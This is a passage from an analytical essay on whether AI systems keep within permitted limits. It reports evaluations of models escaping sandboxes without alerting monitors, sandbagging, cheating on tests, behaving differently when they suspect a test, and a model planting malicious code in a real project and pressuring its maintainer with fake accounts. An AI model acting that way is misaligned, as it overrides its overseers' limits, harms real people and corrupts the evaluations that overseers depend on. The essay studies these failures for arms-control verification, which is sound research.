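The third system in the table shows why requiring human approval for launches is no substitute for a compute limit. A large model with no access to weapons could still help someone design a pathogen or break into a power grid, and a rule about launches would not cover either. Baker and colleagues make the related point that even if monitors can prove that a model's training took fewer than a given number of operations, someone still has to show that this limit addresses the danger that worried the governments.

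Governments could adopt both rules, but checking compliance with one would reveal little about compliance with the other. The compute scheme is designed to detect thousands of chips working for months. The small launch model could run on a single server in a command post, which the scheme's second step would exclude as too small to matter.

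## Whether an AI system keeps to what it is permitted to do

A rule that software may not attack without human approval can fail in two ways. The government may secretly allow such attacks, or it may sincerely forbid them and the software may carry one out anyway. Missile treaties hardly had to deal with the second problem. The nearest precedent is British officials' worry in 1962 that a mechanical fault could launch a missile.

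Suppose a rival is 95% sure that a government has really forbidden its drones to attack without approval. Suppose also that the software obeys in 999 engagements out of 1,000. If the engagements are independent, the software has about a 37% chance of obeying in all of the next 1,000. The rival should therefore put the chance that an officer approved every attack at about 35%, even though it trusts the government almost entirely.

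Unreliable software also makes a breach harder to interpret. Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a rival secretly permits unapproved attacks. They put the chance of seeing one within a year at 90% if the rival permits them, and at 10% if the rival forbids them but its software sometimes attacks anyway. After seeing one, they should put the chance of secret permission at about 69%. If the software never attacked without permission, they could be certain. A cheating government can therefore blame its software, and an honest one will struggle to prove that its software was at fault.

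How likely the software is to break the rule depends partly on how its designers enforce it. In System A, the command system in the earlier example, ordinary program code holds each order until an officer approves it. A simpler design would instruct the AI model to ask an officer first. The code works if the model can't get past it, but the instruction works only if the model tends to follow instructions.

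### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, introduced the pairing of capabilities and intentions to AI testing. They proposed testing whether a model has dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computers or deceiving people, and separately whether it has a propensity to use them for harm. They called the second kind of test an "alignment evaluation". The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, which includes respecting the limits on what it may do.

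Shevlane and colleagues' advice to developers resembles worst-case planning. A developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if it could cause extreme harm when misused or misaligned, and should release such a model only with strong evidence that it will behave well. They expected this evidence to be harder to get than evidence of the model's capabilities, because a model has to behave well in a huge variety of situations and testers can try only some of them. For example, a model may say that it doesn't object to being shut down but still resist when it has a real opportunity.

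Developers and governments now run both kinds of test. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Anthropic has tested whether its models could help people with little expertise carry out the main steps of a biological threat. AISI has tested how readily Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, sabotages research. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the model did not start any sabotage by itself. But when testers placed it partway through a task in which sabotage had already begun, it continued the sabotage twice as often as earlier models.

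In an AISI experiment, researchers asked models to try to leave a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what software can reach, while a monitoring program watched their actions. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, says that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, refused in 64% of runs. When it did try to leave the most weakly protected sandbox, it succeeded without raising an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It therefore escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The refusals are evidence of a tendency, while the 45% measures a capability. An equally able version that never refused would escape unnoticed in 45% of all runs, nearly three times as often.

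### Why a test can miss an ability

Robert Gates argued that lacking a capability can rule out an intention. The same reasoning would be useful for AI, because a model that can't get past a barrier won't do so, whatever its tendencies. But a model that fails a test of that ability may still have it.

Some of a model's abilities may stay hidden until someone finds the right way to use it. Shevlane and colleagues point out that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could greatly improve its results. Abilities also depend on tools. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) notes that a model with internet access can do more, including more harm, so a test without that access may understate what the deployed system can do.

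Testers can also stop too soon. If a model succeeds at a task in 1% of attempts, 50 attempts will more likely than not produce no success. Yet a system that attempts the task thousands of times a day would succeed often. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers say they now get far less time with each model before its release, and the computing for the tests has become more expensive.

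A model may also deliberately perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. In December 2025 AISI published a comparison of ten methods for detecting this. Other times, a test overstates a model's ability. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* warns that a model may seem to have solved a difficult problem when it has exploited a flaw in the test.

### The attack of July 2026

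The most detailed evidence about a model exceeding its limits comes from an accident. In July 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 an exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says AISI had deliberately left internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted.

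Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI had not told the models to avoid the internet. Mythos 5 had written that the people it was targeting were simulated. The attack might therefore have been an honest mistake, in which case better information should have prevented it.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this for AISI. They took the model's summary of its work from just before the attack and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while another program simulated the responses so that nothing reached the internet. They ran the test 25 times for each of nine amounts of added information. Separately, they asked the model whether attacking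 would harm a real person and whether it was allowed.

The added information did not lower the attack rate. With all 16 statements, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, although after about four it already answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. Five of the six other models in the main comparison also frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would hurt someone. This result depends partly on the question, because when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between words and actions was clear in just three models.

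Prohibiting the attack worked much better than giving the model information. With an added section telling it not to attack, Mythos 5 continued in only 3 of 25 runs, though with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The prohibition was in the model's summary, and an instruction from the operator might have had more effect.

Anthropic tested reminders to stay within the task when it investigated incidents in which its models had reached real systems during exercises that were supposed to be offline. A reminder stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays if it came immediately before the model's next action, but in only 40% if the model had taken three more turns since. One of the incidents lasted more than 1,800 actions. If military software behaved similarly, an order given at the start of a long mission might have little effect by the end.

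The behavior of another model in those incidents, Claude Opus 4.7, seemed to depend on whether it had permission. It identified its target as a real company but treated the company as part of the exercise. Evidence that the company was real made almost no difference to its behavior. A notice prohibiting access cut the share of replays in which it acted against the company from about 69% to 23%, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero.

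Järviniemi and colleagues then put eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI through 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a stated target, and recorded how often they tried to deliver malicious code to somebody else:

| Model | Runs with an attempt | Main reason given for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
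| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros at the bottom mean different things. If the models' written reasoning is a fair guide, Opus 5.5 is like Britain in Betts's example, which could attack American cities but would not. GPT-5.5 is more like Libya, which might have attacked if it could. A more capable GPT-5.5 could therefore be dangerous even with the same tendencies.

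### Rule-breaking in other tests

AISI counts it as cheating when a model attempts its task by doing something out of bounds or explicitly prohibited. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI had tested by July 2026 tried this at least sometimes in cybersecurity exercises, and that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests. CyberScoop reported that AISI found no link between a model's capability and how often it cheated, and that researchers suspected differences in training. If there is no such link, a cap on capability would not by itself make models cheat less.

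Even models from the same company differ enormously. Anthropic gave eight of its own models two kinds of simulated task that they could not complete within the limits it had set. One was a hacking exercise, in which severely harmful actions included faking an identity and planting malicious code. The other was ordinary technical work, such as programming, inside a sandbox:

| Model | Hacking runs with a severely harmful action | Technical runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
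|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |

A state that knew which company supplied a rival's software would learn little about whether the software keeps to its limits. Software that keeps to its limits in one kind of task may also break them in another. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox, but it did something severely harmful in a third of the hacking runs. Anthropic warns that the rates of harmful behaviour in the hacking runs are probably inflated, because the program that ran the exercises tried to provoke misbehaviour.

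An average cheating rate can also obscure large differences between tests. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a tentative post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs overall, but almost never in most of the tests and often in two. A government would need to know whether its own use resembled the tests where the model often cheated, and none of the tests involved weapons.

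Real incidents avoid the artificiality of tests, but they don't show how often agents misbehave. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and nobody knows how many other tasks those agents completed properly.

### Models that suspect a test

Good results are harder to trust if the model may have recognised the test. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The model may have considered this without believing it, and even believing it would not show that the model behaved differently as a result.

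Other evidence suggests that some models do behave differently when they think they are being tested. In one of peralice's tests, telling Fable 5.2 that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced its cheating from 34% to 7%. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, which went from 57% to 53%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's search for such effects inside Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, readings of the model's internal activity connected an awareness of being tested to a specific choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic did not estimate how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

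A model could break a rule far more often on real missions than in tests, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model never breaks a rule when it classifies its situation as a possible test, but breaks it half the time otherwise. If it classifies 96% of test runs this way, it will break the rule in only 2% of them. If it classifies 10% of real missions this way, it will break the rule on 45% of them.

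The newer Anthropic models in AISI's table attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they also raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often. Mythos 5 raised it in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement is real. Suspicion can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the responses it was receiving were fabricated, and it might be more careful if it thought real people were involved.

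### How far the comparison with states holds

Researchers can study a model in ways that no intelligence service can study a government. AISI replayed the moment before Mythos 5's attack 225 times, whereas nobody can replay October 1973 with one report changed to see whether Israel would have mobilised. Anthropic gave the individual pieces of evidence from one of Mythos 5's incidents to separate copies of the model, which classified 79% of them as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such signs in only about 1% of its actions. This suggests that the model could read the evidence correctly but that its commitment to the task distorted its reading. Historians who suspect the same of Chamberlain cannot test it this way.

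Researchers can also look inside a model, which seems to offer the first-hand access to plans that Rosato says governments lack. So far this has produced only weak evidence. Anthropic's tools suggested that some of Mythos 5's statements did not match its internal state, but one of those tools can produce false explanations. A model's written reasoning is easier to interpret, though it may be incomplete, and newer models can do more without it. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing out any steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Mills (2026) reported in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that OpenAI's chief scientist expects models' thoughts to become still harder to monitor.

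A model's answers about its own conduct are little evidence of whether it will keep to what it is permitted to do, since a model that is about to attack can condemn the attack as easily as one that isn't. Its answers can also depend on who it is told will read them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers normally, but in 27% when Anthropic told it that the answer was a private note.

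In some respects a model is less predictable than a government. A change of leader can overturn a state's plans, but that usually takes years, while a software update can replace a model overnight. In AISI's exercises the attack rate fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1, but a different update could have raised it. Copies of a model also share its faults, so an unusual situation that might lead a few of an army's 1,000 officers to disobey could lead 1,000 copies of a model to break the same rule at once.

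Deterrence also works differently, because the threat of retaliation gives a government a reason to keep its promise but affects the software only through that government's efforts to control it. A rival could therefore frighten the government into trying harder to control the software without making the software any more likely to stay within its permitted limits.

Only the party that holds a model can copy and rerun it. A government could give its rival a copy to test, but the rival might then learn how to deceive or defeat the system. The government would more probably hand over a summary of its own test results. Even if that summary truthfully reported no breaches in 100 tests, the true breach rate could be as high as about 3%, and much higher if the model had recognised the tests.
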